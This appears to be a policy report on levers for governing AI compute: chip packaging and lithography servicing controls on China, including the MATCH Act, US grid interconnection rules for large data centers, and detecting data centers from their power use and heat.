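Restricting packaging is a weak way to deny China accelerators. Chinese companies can already package them, and a government willing to pay for low yields can add packaging capacity faster than it could build advanced logic factories. Refusing to package Chinese designs abroad still has some effect, because it forces designers to use Chinese plants that waste more dies and memory. At a packaging yield of 80%, a designer needs about 23% more of both than at 98%. This waste matters most while HBM is scarce, but it shrinks as Chinese plants improve.

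The January 2025 rule uses packaging more effectively. It aims to keep advanced dies from restricted buyers and relies on packagers mainly for information. This can work without a US monopoly on packaging, as long as the United States controls the supply of advanced dies and has enough trustworthy packagers that honest designers can easily use one.

Verification is also less vulnerable to the spread of packaging capacity. If ASE, Amkor and Intel take a larger share, inspectors will have more plants to visit but can use the same method at each. A secret plant would still need logic dies and memory, so its purchases should leave a gap in someone's records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore recommends that monitoring begin with HBM production and logic dies and continue through packaging.

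That safeguard is weaker in a country that makes everything itself. If SMIC supplied the dies, CXMT the memory and JCET the packaging, all the records would come from companies under one government, which could order them to falsify their figures so that they matched. Inspectors would need access to all three companies' factories, because a count at the packaging plant alone could balance while a second plant received undeclared dies and memory stacks.

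## Withholding service and parts from lithography machines

SMIC prints its most advanced logic dies on immersion DUV lithography machines from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market. An export ban on new machines does not affect those already in Chinese factories, but they still need parts, software and skilled repair. A government that can cut these off has some control over the machines for as long as they run.

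### What keeps an immersion machine running

An immersion DUV machine sends pulses of ultraviolet laser light through a patterned plate called a mask, then through a large lens that shrinks the pattern onto the wafer. A film of water between the lens and the wafer allows finer detail than air would. The wafer rides on a moving stage, and sensors track its position so that each new layer lines up with the ones below. The remaining alignment error, called "overlay", is about two nanometers in good machines, roughly the width of ten silicon atoms.

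Almost every component described above wears out or drifts. The laser uses up its gas and erodes its own chamber, ultraviolet light slowly damages the optics, and the stage and sensors need recalibration. ASML therefore keeps full-time staff at its customers' factories, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. These staff do preventive maintenance, calibrate the machines and swap parts, because every hour of downtime costs the factory money.

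Drift matters more for AI chips than for older ones. SMIC prints a layer in several passes, which works only if the passes line up. A machine whose overlay error (the misalignment between passes) had grown from two nanometers to four might still make good chips for cars but ruin most accelerator dies.

A factory can do some of this work itself. The division is roughly as follows:

| Task | Could a Chinese factory do it without ASML? |
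|---|---|
| Cleaning, inspection and simple part swaps | Yes, while it has the parts |
| Replacing worn parts of the laser | Probably, with experienced engineers and a source of parts |
| Recalibration after a major repair | Partly, since some of it depends on ASML's software and test equipment |
| Replacing the main lens | No, because the German company Zeiss makes it for ASML |
| Software updates | No, though the machine can keep running on its old version |

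China could replace ASML's service labor more easily than its parts. ASML hires its field engineers for China locally, according to ChinaTalk, and flies in specialists from the Netherlands only for certain jobs. If ASML left, the local engineers could do much the same work for the factories or for contractors, probably at higher pay. Among the parts, the lasers come mainly from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany would all have some control over the supply of a complete set of parts.

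### Who may sell and service the machines now

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so there are none there to service. The rules for immersion DUV are looser. The Netherlands began requiring export licenses for the newer immersion models in 2023 and extended the requirement to two older models a year later. Van Gerven (2026) describes these license requirements as a partial restriction in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*.

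The Dutch rules also cover software and technology for the controlled models, so some servicing needs a license too. In practice, servicing has continued. Both the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese factories, even if selling the same machines there would now be illegal.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, from supporting advanced chip production in China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA therefore can't service tools at factories there that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can, and they earn money from work that their American competitors had to give up. Resentment of this is one reason for the bill now before Congress.

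### What the MATCH Act would cover

Lawmakers from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. The House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers chipmaking equipment that no "country of concern" (a group that includes China and Russia) produces in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Officials would judge this as of the day the bill became law, so a machine would stay on the list even if Chinese companies later learned to make it. The bill also names some equipment outright, including every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay, and the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in HBM.

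The second part of the bill covers any plant in a country of concern that makes advanced chips, except existing plants that foreign companies own and operate, such as Samsung's in China. It also covers every plant linked to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, the flash-memory maker YMTC or any Chinese manufacturer of chipmaking tools, whatever the plant makes. An old SMIC factory that makes chips for washing machines would lose service along with the ones that make accelerators. Research agreements count as links, so the bill could reach some foreign companies' laboratories outside China.

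"Servicing" is just as broad. It includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and sharing good maintenance practices, whether done remotely or on site. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who advised a SMIC technician by telephone would be servicing the machine.

ChinaTalk considers it unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still supply lasers if ASML could no longer service the machines. The bill as introduced is clearer, because a separate clause bars exports to a covered plant of anything subject to American export rules, even a foreign product containing a single chip made with American equipment. A laser with modern control electronics would almost certainly fall under that clause. Enforcement is more uncertain, since ChinaTalk expects the administration to do little beyond the minimum.

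The bill gives diplomacy a limited time:

| Days after the bill becomes law | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 | Officials list the covered equipment and plants |
| 90 | They brief Congress on the talks with allies |
| 150 | They certify that every allied supplier country has matching controls, or name those that don't |
| Up to 240 | The latest deadline, if officials use a single extension for allies that are taking concrete steps |

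If an ally did not act by the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's exports and ban service at the covered plants. It could do this through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the American components inside the machines. It could lift these controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones.

The timetable also gives Chinese factories at least 150 days to buy parts. That is about five times the notice that Chinese companies used to stockpile memory before the HBM ban, and the factories' operators have known about this bill since April. Officials who want the extension have to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling of equipment, but the bill sets no such condition for the first 150 days.

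The controls appeal to supporters largely because a later president could not simply withdraw them. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* points out that loosening them would take another act of Congress. The version introduced in the House would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk's description of the controls as nearly permanent is too strong for that version.

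### How the bill changed, and the Dutch response

Lawmakers narrowed the bill within about two weeks. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributed the cuts to objections from allies and American technology companies. The revised version still restricted immersion DUV machines throughout China. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) described a shift toward more targeted controls, days before a scheduled vote in the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

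The committee advanced a version of the bill. By July, senators planned to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a measure that might otherwise stall gives it a better chance of passing. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

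Faisal also reports that negotiators had softened the service provisions, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. The effect depends on how officials would treat applications, because the original text also required a license but set a policy of refusing every one. If the new version drops that policy, officials could allow repairs at a plant that makes chips for appliances and refuse them at one that makes accelerators. If they refused nearly every application, the change would make little difference to ASML. Some later coverage, including *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026), still described the bill as barring service.

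The Dutch government has opposed the bill throughout. By late June its ministers had visited Washington twice in a short period to discuss it, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). That month the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, partly hoping to persuade Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary.

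In November the Dutch government formally rejected the bill. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach into another country's export policy "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands aimed to keep the bill from passing. The government objects mainly to another country deciding its export policy. It already restricts immersion machines under Dutch law, and its position does not rule out choosing to limit service as well.

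On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had warned that the bill was too broad and needed amendment. Gallego said it might slip to the following year if lawmakers could not finish in time for the defense bill, but he still expected enough support for continued restrictions. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against the bill.

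### A simple model of a fleet without service

How much would a service ban reduce Chinese production? The simplest model assumes that China gets no new machines and that a fixed share of the existing ones stops working each year:

machines left after t years = starting number × (1 − yearly loss)^t

Press accounts have put the number of machines in China at about 1,400, but they give no checkable source, and ASML's published results show China's share of sales, not the number of working machines. This section uses 1,400 only as a round starting number, and the percentages would be the same for a fleet of any size.

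| Yearly loss | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,358 | 1,278 | 1,202 |
| 8% | 1,288 | 1,090 | 923 |
| 20% | 1,120 | 717 | 459 |
| 50% | 700 | 175 | 44 |

If China lost 8% of its machines a year, it would still have 78% of them after three years, compared with 12.5% if it lost half each year. The loss rate affects the model's results far more than any other input, and it is a guess, because no large fleet of immersion machines has yet lost its manufacturer's support.

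Stored parts delay the decline. If the factories had enough parts for one year, the fleet that shrinks by 8% a year would have about 1,185 machines after three years instead of 1,090. Each further year of parts would delay the decline by another year.

Factories could also cannibalize broken machines for parts. Suppose that for every two machines that break, one supplies the part that gets the other running again. The yearly loss falls from 8% to 4%, and about 1,240 machines are left after three years. If one stripped machine can repair three others, the loss falls to 2% and about 1,320 are left. This works well for random failures but much less well for parts that wear out at a predictable rate, such as laser chambers, because the stripped machine's chamber is likely to be nearly worn out too. Parts from an older model may also not fit a newer one.

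A count of surviving machines also misses how badly some of them run. If the original 1,400 machines worked 95% of the time and the remaining 1,090 work 80% of the time, the number of machines falls by 22% but total working hours fall by 34%. Poorer overlay would reduce the number of good chips further.

### How few machines AI chips need

The fleet model has a more serious weakness as a guide to AI. Most Chinese immersion machines don't make accelerators. Suppose each of the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected of SMIC passes through an immersion machine 40 times, and each machine can handle 100,000 passes a month:

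60,000 × 40 ÷ 100,000 = 24 machines

Both inputs are assumptions, and the real number could easily be two or three times as high. But even 72 machines would be only about 5% of a fleet of 1,400. If the Chinese government prioritized accelerators, it could let hundreds of other machines stop, move the best engineers and parts to a few dozen, and keep its AI chip production going for years. The harm would fall on Chinese makers of ordinary chips and their customers.

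Such a transfer has limits. The most advanced work needs the newest machines, and China has the fewest of these to strip for parts. Other owners would resist giving up profitable equipment, although a state that treats accelerators as a priority could compensate or overrule them. Still, a service ban covering many plants mainly threatens China's wider chip industry. It would affect AI chip production quickly only if the parts that wear out first were ones China could neither stockpile nor copy.

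### Evidence on how fast output would fall

The highest estimate comes from unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk, who suggest that all the tools would be inoperable within a year. In the fleet model, that would mean a yearly loss close to 100%. A loss that high seems unlikely if local engineers stay and factories have stockpiled parts, and ChinaTalk itself doesn't expect the factories to halt suddenly.

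The best available test of withholding service began in October 2022, when American toolmakers had to stop servicing China's advanced factories. In 2025, Huawei was still making accelerators in volume, using logic dies from several sources, and SMIC was adding advanced capacity. So a factory can keep running for at least three years after losing some of its most important service contracts.

That experience is weaker evidence about lithography than about other tools. For etching and deposition, the factories could turn to Chinese toolmakers or to Tokyo Electron, which could go on servicing its own machines, and purchases through shell companies reportedly reduced the disruption further. ASML's engineers stayed, so nobody has yet seen how an advanced Chinese factory would run without the only company that fully understands its lithography machines.

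Independent suppliers would fill part of the gap. Beijing RSLaser could provide replacement lasers. Unauthorized copies of parts are also common in the chip industry, because a leaked design lets another company make and sell the part. These suppliers don't need to match ASML's quality, since a laser that lasts half as long can still keep a machine running if the factory can buy twice as many. Quality matters more for lenses, because a small flaw in one spoils every wafer, but they need replacing much less often.

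Complete Chinese lithography machines are further away. SMIC was reportedly testing a Chinese immersion machine in 2025, and Chinese engineers had reportedly built an EUV prototype that could produce light but not yet working chips. A test machine has to run for months at high speed without losing alignment before a factory can depend on it, and a manufacturer then has to build dozens. ChinaTalk judges that if China lost its ASML machines, its advanced chipmaking could stop for some years.

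ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues, as NVIDIA does, that limiting sales only pushes Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. Both companies have an interest in saying so, and the EUV ban already gives China a strong reason to try. The argument is stronger against limiting service than against limiting sales. A factory with well-maintained ASML machines has little reason to risk its wafers on an unproven Chinese one. If ASML stopped supporting those machines, the factory would have to help Chinese suppliers improve, giving them test time and feedback they couldn't get with money alone.

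The MATCH Act is also meant to slow this down. It covers the Chinese toolmakers' own plants, so they would lose access to foreign components for the machines they are developing. That loss may have a more lasting effect than the failures of old ASML machines, though the restriction would be just as hard to enforce against companies that buy through intermediaries.

The cost to ASML is considerable but shrinking as China's share of its business falls. China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*, and the company expected about 20% for 2026. TrendForce gives China's share of machine sales as 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales were at risk. JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%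 in expectation of the bill. That cut is probably a better measure of the damage than China's 2025 share, because ASML had already lost much of its Chinese business. A loss of that size would hurt ASML, which has to pay for its next generation of machines, but would not threaten its survival.

A service ban would probably make Chinese production slower, costlier and less reliable over several years. A government that wants a quick effect on AI chips would do better to focus on restricting short-lived parts for the newest machines, without giving months of notice. The ban on new immersion machines has a separate, more predictable effect. Even if every existing machine kept working, China could not add many more until its own manufacturers were ready to supply them.

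### What ASML's engineers can see

Service also gives ASML information about Chinese factories that few other foreigners have. An engineer who maintains the machines knows how many there are, which models they are, how often they run and how quickly they use up parts. The lasers record their pulse counts, so a service log can provide a rough estimate of how many wafers a machine has exposed.

Machine logs and parts deliveries could support an agreement to limit chip production. Suppose a factory declares 60,000 advanced wafers a month, each needing 40 passes through an immersion machine. Its logs should show about 2.4 million passes. If they show 3 million, the extra 600,000 would be enough for another 15,000 wafers. Test runs and repeated work might explain some of the difference, but inspectors would know to ask about it. Deliveries of laser parts would provide a second, outside check,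 because a factory that hid some of its machines would still need parts for them.

This knowledge now belongs to ASML and its customers, and foreign governments have no general right to it. Contracts protect the customers' secrets, and a locally hired engineer who passed them to a foreign government could face prosecution in China. So an agreement would have to authorize the reporting openly, with China's consent. A country could also reserve a few machines for its own technicians and keep them out of ASML's records, so inspectors would first need to count every machine.

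If ASML withdrew its engineers, foreigners would lose the information they get from service logs and parts orders. Independent repair companies that answer to Chinese customers and the Chinese government would take over the logs, and factories would buy parts from suppliers whose records no foreigner could check. The licensing version of the MATCH Act could preserve some of this information if officials allowed service at certain plants on condition that ASML reported how many machines it found there and how heavily the plants used them. Chinese factories might refuse those terms, but they would then have to do without the parts. If ASML left altogether and the governments later reached an agreement, inspectors would first have to find out how many machines still worked and where the factories had moved them.

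## Using grid connections and power contracts as a point of permission

A data center needs electricity for as long as it runs, much as a lithography machine needs parts and service. In the United States, several organizations have to agree before a large data center gets electricity. A government could in principle refuse to connect a site, or connect it only if the owner accepted conditions on AI development. But legislatures gave these organizations their powers to keep the grid reliable and divide its costs fairly, and those purposes limit what else they can demand.

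### How a large data center gets connected

In much of the United States, a regional grid operator runs the transmission lines and the wholesale power market, while local utilities own the wires and serve customers. The largest operator, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers.

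A developer in PJM's region applies to the local utility, which does the interconnection study and then arranges transmission service with PJM. If the project needs only local upgrades, PJM just checks that they won't harm the wider grid. The developer signs a service contract on state-regulated terms, and the utility energizes the site once the equipment is ready. Many data centers start well below their full demand and increase their use over time.

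| Stage | Who can refuse or set conditions | What they learn about the site |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building permits | City or county, state environmental agency | Floor area, water use, backup generators |
| Request for power | Local utility | Location, peak demand, desired start date |
| Study | Utility and grid operator | How quickly demand can change, whether the site can cut its use |
| Grid upgrades | Utility, and the state for new power lines | Construction schedule, the customer's ability to pay |
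| Service contract | Utility and state utility commission | Contracted megawatts, minimum payments, legal name of the customer |
| Energization and operation | Utility, and the grid operator in emergencies | Actual demand, hour by hour or faster |

Nobody in this process needs to know how many accelerators the building holds or what they compute. The customer may be a property developer that later leases the building to an AI company, so even the name on the contract may not show who will use the power.

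Requests are also a poor guide to what will be built, because developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project. Some grid operators discourage duplicate requests with fees. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central states, charges $10,000 to apply and requires a $100,000 deposit for the study. In November 2026, PJM's planned emergency purchase of new generating capacity shrank from 6,800 megawatts to possibly as little as 630 after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The Energy Department wants better records and told FERC that continuously tracking whether each project starts up, shrinks or is abandoned would help assign costs to the right customers (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

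### What federal regulators have ordered

In October 2025 the Energy Department proposed that FERC regulate how customers with loads of 20 megawatts or more connect to the transmission system. The department wanted standard deposits, joint studies of new customers and new power plants, and a rule that customers pay for all the upgrades they need. State regulators objected, because the states had traditionally controlled these connections.

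On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. It suggested defining a large load as a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, FERC relied on its existing power over transmission service and avoided claiming any new authority over the connections themselves. The orders do not apply to most of Texas or to regions without a regional grid operator, including much of the Southeast and Northwest, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

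The choice of threshold affects how much AI computing these rules would cover. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, then:

50,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 36,000 H100s

A 20-megawatt threshold would cover sites with about 14,000 accelerators or more. Since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, a 50-megawatt threshold would cover most sites that could train one alone. But newer accelerators do more work per watt, so the largest site below the threshold becomes more capable every year. A developer could also spread a training run across several smaller sites.

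The June orders would give grid operators much more information and control. FERC asked whether the operators' rules should require hourly demand forecasts, live measurements and equipment that lets the operator disconnect a site remotely. It also thought customers should disclose similar pending requests. It considered 60 to 90 days long enough for a study, though some regions take about nine months.

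PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) was a plan for the years when demand might exceed supply. In an emergency, new large loads that did not bring enough generation would have to cut their use before other customers. PJM would tell each utility how much to cut, and states and utilities would identify the sites affected. PJM would also keep a registry of every large load, recording its location, size, start date, backup generation and fuel.

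FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found the plan intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory. Gayed's investor newsletter, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (2026), quotes FERC's objection that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". Gayed also reports that FERC accepted the 50-megawatt definition and the registry. The decision largely left the states to decide who loses power first.

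FERC had also rejected a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor. The monitor wanted PJM to make large customers wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them, as RTO Insider explains. FERC found the complaint procedurally inadequate but acknowledged that it raised "very important issues", according to a summary circulated by the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC (2026)). So there is still no clear rule allowing a grid operator to turn away a data center because power is short, let alone because of what it computes.

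The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That would take far longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind, although PJM's review would cover more. FERC has yet to decide on the proposals. In June, Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to produce them, according to Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

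### Why Texas can do more

Texas has already enacted duties that PJM could not impose. ERCOT runs a separate grid that covers most of the state, and FERC has little authority over it, so the state legislature can set the rules for both the grid operator and retail customers.

Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies mainly to new customers of 75 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 54,000 H100s by the calculation above. These customers must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, and tell the utility whether they are seeking power for a similar project elsewhere in the state. They must also disclose their backup generators.

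Under the law, when ERCOT has nearly exhausted its other reserves, it can direct utilities to order large customers with substantial backup generation to switch to that generation or reduce their use. If the shortage becomes bad enough for rolling blackouts, utilities can cut off large loads connected after 2025, which must have equipment installed for this purpose. State regulators can also reject or set conditions on some plans to connect a large customer directly to an existing power plant.

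This is the closest American law comes to a power to shut down data centers, but it cuts off only their grid supply. A site with enough fuel for its own generators can obey a Texas emergency order and keep training a model. PJM's rejected plan also allowed customers to switch to their own generators. That would relieve the grid, but it wouldn't help a government trying to stop a training run.

### Could a power regulator add conditions about AI?

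In the June order, FERC called itself "a creature of statute", with only the powers Congress has given it. It must ensure that transmission rates, and the practices that directly affect them, are fair. A requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities has no obvious effect on those rates.

Civil rights groups once asked the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to ban racial discrimination in hiring by the companies it regulated. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the commission's duty to act in the public interest did not let it pursue every worthy public goal. The commission could keep the costs of discrimination out of customers' rates, because regulating rates was part of its job, but it had no general power over employment. A court would probably apply the same limit to AI safety conditions.

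Disclosure has the best chance under existing law because some facts about computing matter to the grid. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators calculate and pause together, so the site's power demand can swing sharply within seconds. A grid operator therefore has a good reason to ask whether a site will train models and what equipment smooths out the swings. It would have much more trouble justifying questions about the model's abilities or the identity of every company renting computing time. Confidentiality rules might also stop it from passing the answers to an AI regulator.

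| Condition | What power law already supports | What would need new law |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Location, demand, backup generation, equipment that affects the grid | Number of accelerators, who uses them, details of training runs |
| Inspection | Access to meters and electrical equipment | Access to servers, logs and staff |
| Shutdown | Disconnection for emergencies, unsafe equipment or unpaid bills | An order to stop computing, including on backup power |

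States have more freedom than FERC, because their legislatures can pass laws on almost anything that federal law or the Constitution doesn't rule out. A state could require its utilities to ask data centers for AI disclosures, or make disclosure a condition of the tax breaks that more than 30 states offer data centers. A utility commission acting without a new state law would have a weaker legal basis, since its job is usually to ensure adequate service at fair rates. Developers could also avoid a state's requirement by building elsewhere.

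The federal government can ask more of developers when it leases them the land. In January 2025 President Biden issued an executive order on leasing federal land for AI data centers, which called for developers to cooperate with government evaluations of the models on those sites. President Trump revoked it six months later. A lease condition avoids many of the legal problems with power regulation because the developer is free to build elsewhere, but for the same reason it applies only to companies that want federal land.

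If Congress passed a law on frontier AI, the grid connection could be a convenient place to enforce it. Many American utilities already wait for a local inspector to approve a building's wiring before they turn on the power. They could also wait for a certificate from an AI regulator. The utility would only have to check that the certificate was valid, while the regulator would count accelerators and review the owner's plans. The law would also have to cover existing sites and require owners to turn off their own generators when told to.

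### Moratoria on new data centers

Governments have stopped new data centers many times, almost always for reasons unrelated to the risks of AI. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data center applications for a year after residents objected to a large project near the city's drinking-water wells. The public did not know which company would use the data center. By early 2026 lawmakers in several states, including New York and Georgia, had proposed statewide pauses, mostly over electricity bills, water and land.

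Ireland and Singapore have gone further. In Ireland, where data centers now use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, the grid operator effectively stopped approving new ones around Dublin for several years. A policy announced in December 2025 allows new connections if developers supply enough generation or storage to match their demand. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, then approved a limited number that met strict efficiency standards.

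These cases show that refusing power or land can delay construction for years, even for rich companies, but that construction can also move elsewhere. During and after Singapore's pause, developers built heavily in Johor, across the border in Malaysia, and sold computing to many of the same customers. A higher level of government can also override a local pause. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that exempts certain large data centers from local zoning.

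A moratorium on new data centers slows the growth of computing power but does not cap it, because existing data centers usually keep running and their owners can replace old accelerators with better ones.

### Running without the grid

In Memphis, xAI started its Colossus data center with mobile gas turbines before the grid could supply all the power it needed. The company still needed an air-pollution permit, and in July 2025 the county health department approved 15 turbines. On-site generation can move the decision about whether a data center gets power from a utility to an air regulator and a gas pipeline company, neither of which has more authority over AI than the utility.

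Private power often costs more, but the extra cost matters less to an AI company than to most factories. An H100 that draws 1.4 kilowatts all year uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents each, that costs about $1,000, compared with a purchase price in the tens of thousands of dollars. Doubling the price of electricity would add another $1,000 a year, which a company may be willing to pay to start months earlier.

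Batteries are a more limited substitute because something has to charge them. A 100-megawatt site would need 400 megawatt-hours of storage to run for four hours, and 2,400 to run for a day. Batteries are most useful in short emergencies, and may let a developer accept an interruptible connection instead of waiting for upgrades. In its work on data centers beside power plants, FERC has required PJM to offer such services, including one with permanently limited and interruptible grid access, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

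Putting a data center beside a power plant can reduce its need for new lines, but doesn't necessarily remove it from regulators' oversight. If both are connected to the grid, FERC regulates the plant's connection, and the data center may still have to satisfy state laws on who can sell electricity to customers, according to Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. FERC has limited netting, in which a customer subtracts its own generation from its demand before paying for transmission. Under the older rules, planners did not fully account for the demand that customers subtracted, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026). FERC now wants these sites to pay for some grid services based on all the power they use. Someone will then have to measure that power, including the part that never crosses the grid, though this would not apply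 to a site with no grid connection.

Power purchase agreements usually give a government little control over a data center's electricity supply. In October 2026 Google agreed to buy 890 megawatts of new nuclear output from Constellation for 20 years, and another 2,700 megawatts from existing plants for 15 years, according to Gayed. Most agreements of this kind set the price and pay for the generator, while the data center takes its electricity from the local grid. If a government canceled one, the buyer would lose money and might struggle to arrange new capacity, but its computers would usually stay on. The connection agreement and the retail service contract govern the physical supply more directly.

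### Turbines and transformers

On-site generation depends on equipment that is itself scarce. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's largest gas turbines. Late in 2025 GE Vernova expected its orders and reservations to reach about 80 gigawatts, while it planned to produce about 20 gigawatts a year:

80 ÷ 20 = 4 years of production

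Three allied governments could therefore restrict most sales of these turbines. But a data center can run on many smaller turbines, piston engines or fuel cells, which come from more manufacturers and often arrive sooner. These alternatives can be less efficient, but an AI company can afford the added expense. A restriction would also hurt countries that need turbines to power homes and hospitals.

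Large transformers, which change the voltage between the transmission lines and the site, take just as long to arrive. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at about 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the ones that connect power plants to the grid. Their supply is much less concentrated than that of turbines. European, Japanese, South Korean and Chinese companies all make them, and the United States imports most of those it uses. An American attempt to withhold transformers from China would target a country that makes more of them than the United States does.

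### Why power is a weak way to deny a rival

No foreign government can refuse a Chinese data center its grid connection. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 50 in the United States. Much of it was wind and solar, which on average produce well below capacity, but China also has plenty of coal plants and makes nearly all the equipment it needs. Some regions have shortages or weak transmission lines. The state can address these by steering data centers to provinces with spare power, as it has tried since 2022.

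China can also use electricity to shape its own AI industry. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments had offered to cut power bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used foreign ones. This works because the authorities that control the subsidies also want data centers to use Chinese chips, so it is a better model for domestic policy than for pressure on a rival.

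In the Gulf, state-backed companies control much of the energy supply and can build quickly for a favored project. Abu Dhabi is planning an AI campus of up to 5 gigawatts, a hundred times FERC's threshold for a large load. The United States has real influence over the project because the campus needs American accelerators, which require export licenses, but it has almost no influence over the electricity supply.

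Cheap power makes worse chips more useful, though it cannot replace good chips one for one. If a Chinese accelerator needs twice as much electricity as an American one for the same work, a country with spare generation can supply the extra power. Tight restrictions on power in the United States would encourage American companies to build data centers in places like the Gulf. The November 2026 chip rule would not fully prevent this, because it exempts buyers headquartered in the United States.

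Controlling electricity is therefore most useful to a government that wants to enforce rules on its own territory. Even there, the utility can only delay connecting a new site or cut off its grid supply. To stop the computing, the government also needs authority over on-site generators.

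## Finding data centers from their power use and heat

Accelerators turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data center needs a large power supply and cooling equipment. Outsiders can often find evidence of either, even in a country whose electricity no foreign government could cut off. A party to an AI agreement could use that evidence to look for a rival's undeclared data centers.

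### From chips to megawatts

NVIDIA's datasheet for its eight-chip H100 server gives a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip:

100,000 × 1.275 kilowatts ≈ 130 megawatts

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that the chips alone draw about 70 megawatts, and that the total is about 150 megawatts with the servers and the network between them. Some papers, including Koopmanschap and Barten's, round to 1 kilowatt per chip, which is too low for actual H100s but about right for the same amount of computing on newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis provides the computing power of 1.11 million H100s on 946 megawatts. That is 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or about 1 kilowatt with another 20% for cooling and other overheads.

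If efficiency rises 1.6 times a year, the same 10 megawatts will support about four times as much computing after three years (1.6³ ≈ 4.1). Recent trends suggest a somewhat slower rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical capacity every ten. The records have therefore grown about 3.3 and 2.3 times a year, which implies that computing per megawatt has risen about 1.4 times a year, or roughly threefold in three years. This estimate is rough because different sites can hold the two records.

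Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts in September 2026 to 904,000 on 395 megawatts two years later, which would multiply its computing per megawatt by about 1.65 each year. But Omaha still has some old chips, and replacing them raises the average faster than new chips improve. Because newer chips do more computing per megawatt, a treaty that required countries to declare every site above 10 megawatts would have to lower the limit to about 3 megawatts after three years to cover the same amount of computing.

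### The signals and who can collect them

| Signal | What it can show | Cooperation an outside government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators, construction progress | None |
| Thermal satellite images | Which parts of a site are running | None |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail | Permission to fly over the site |
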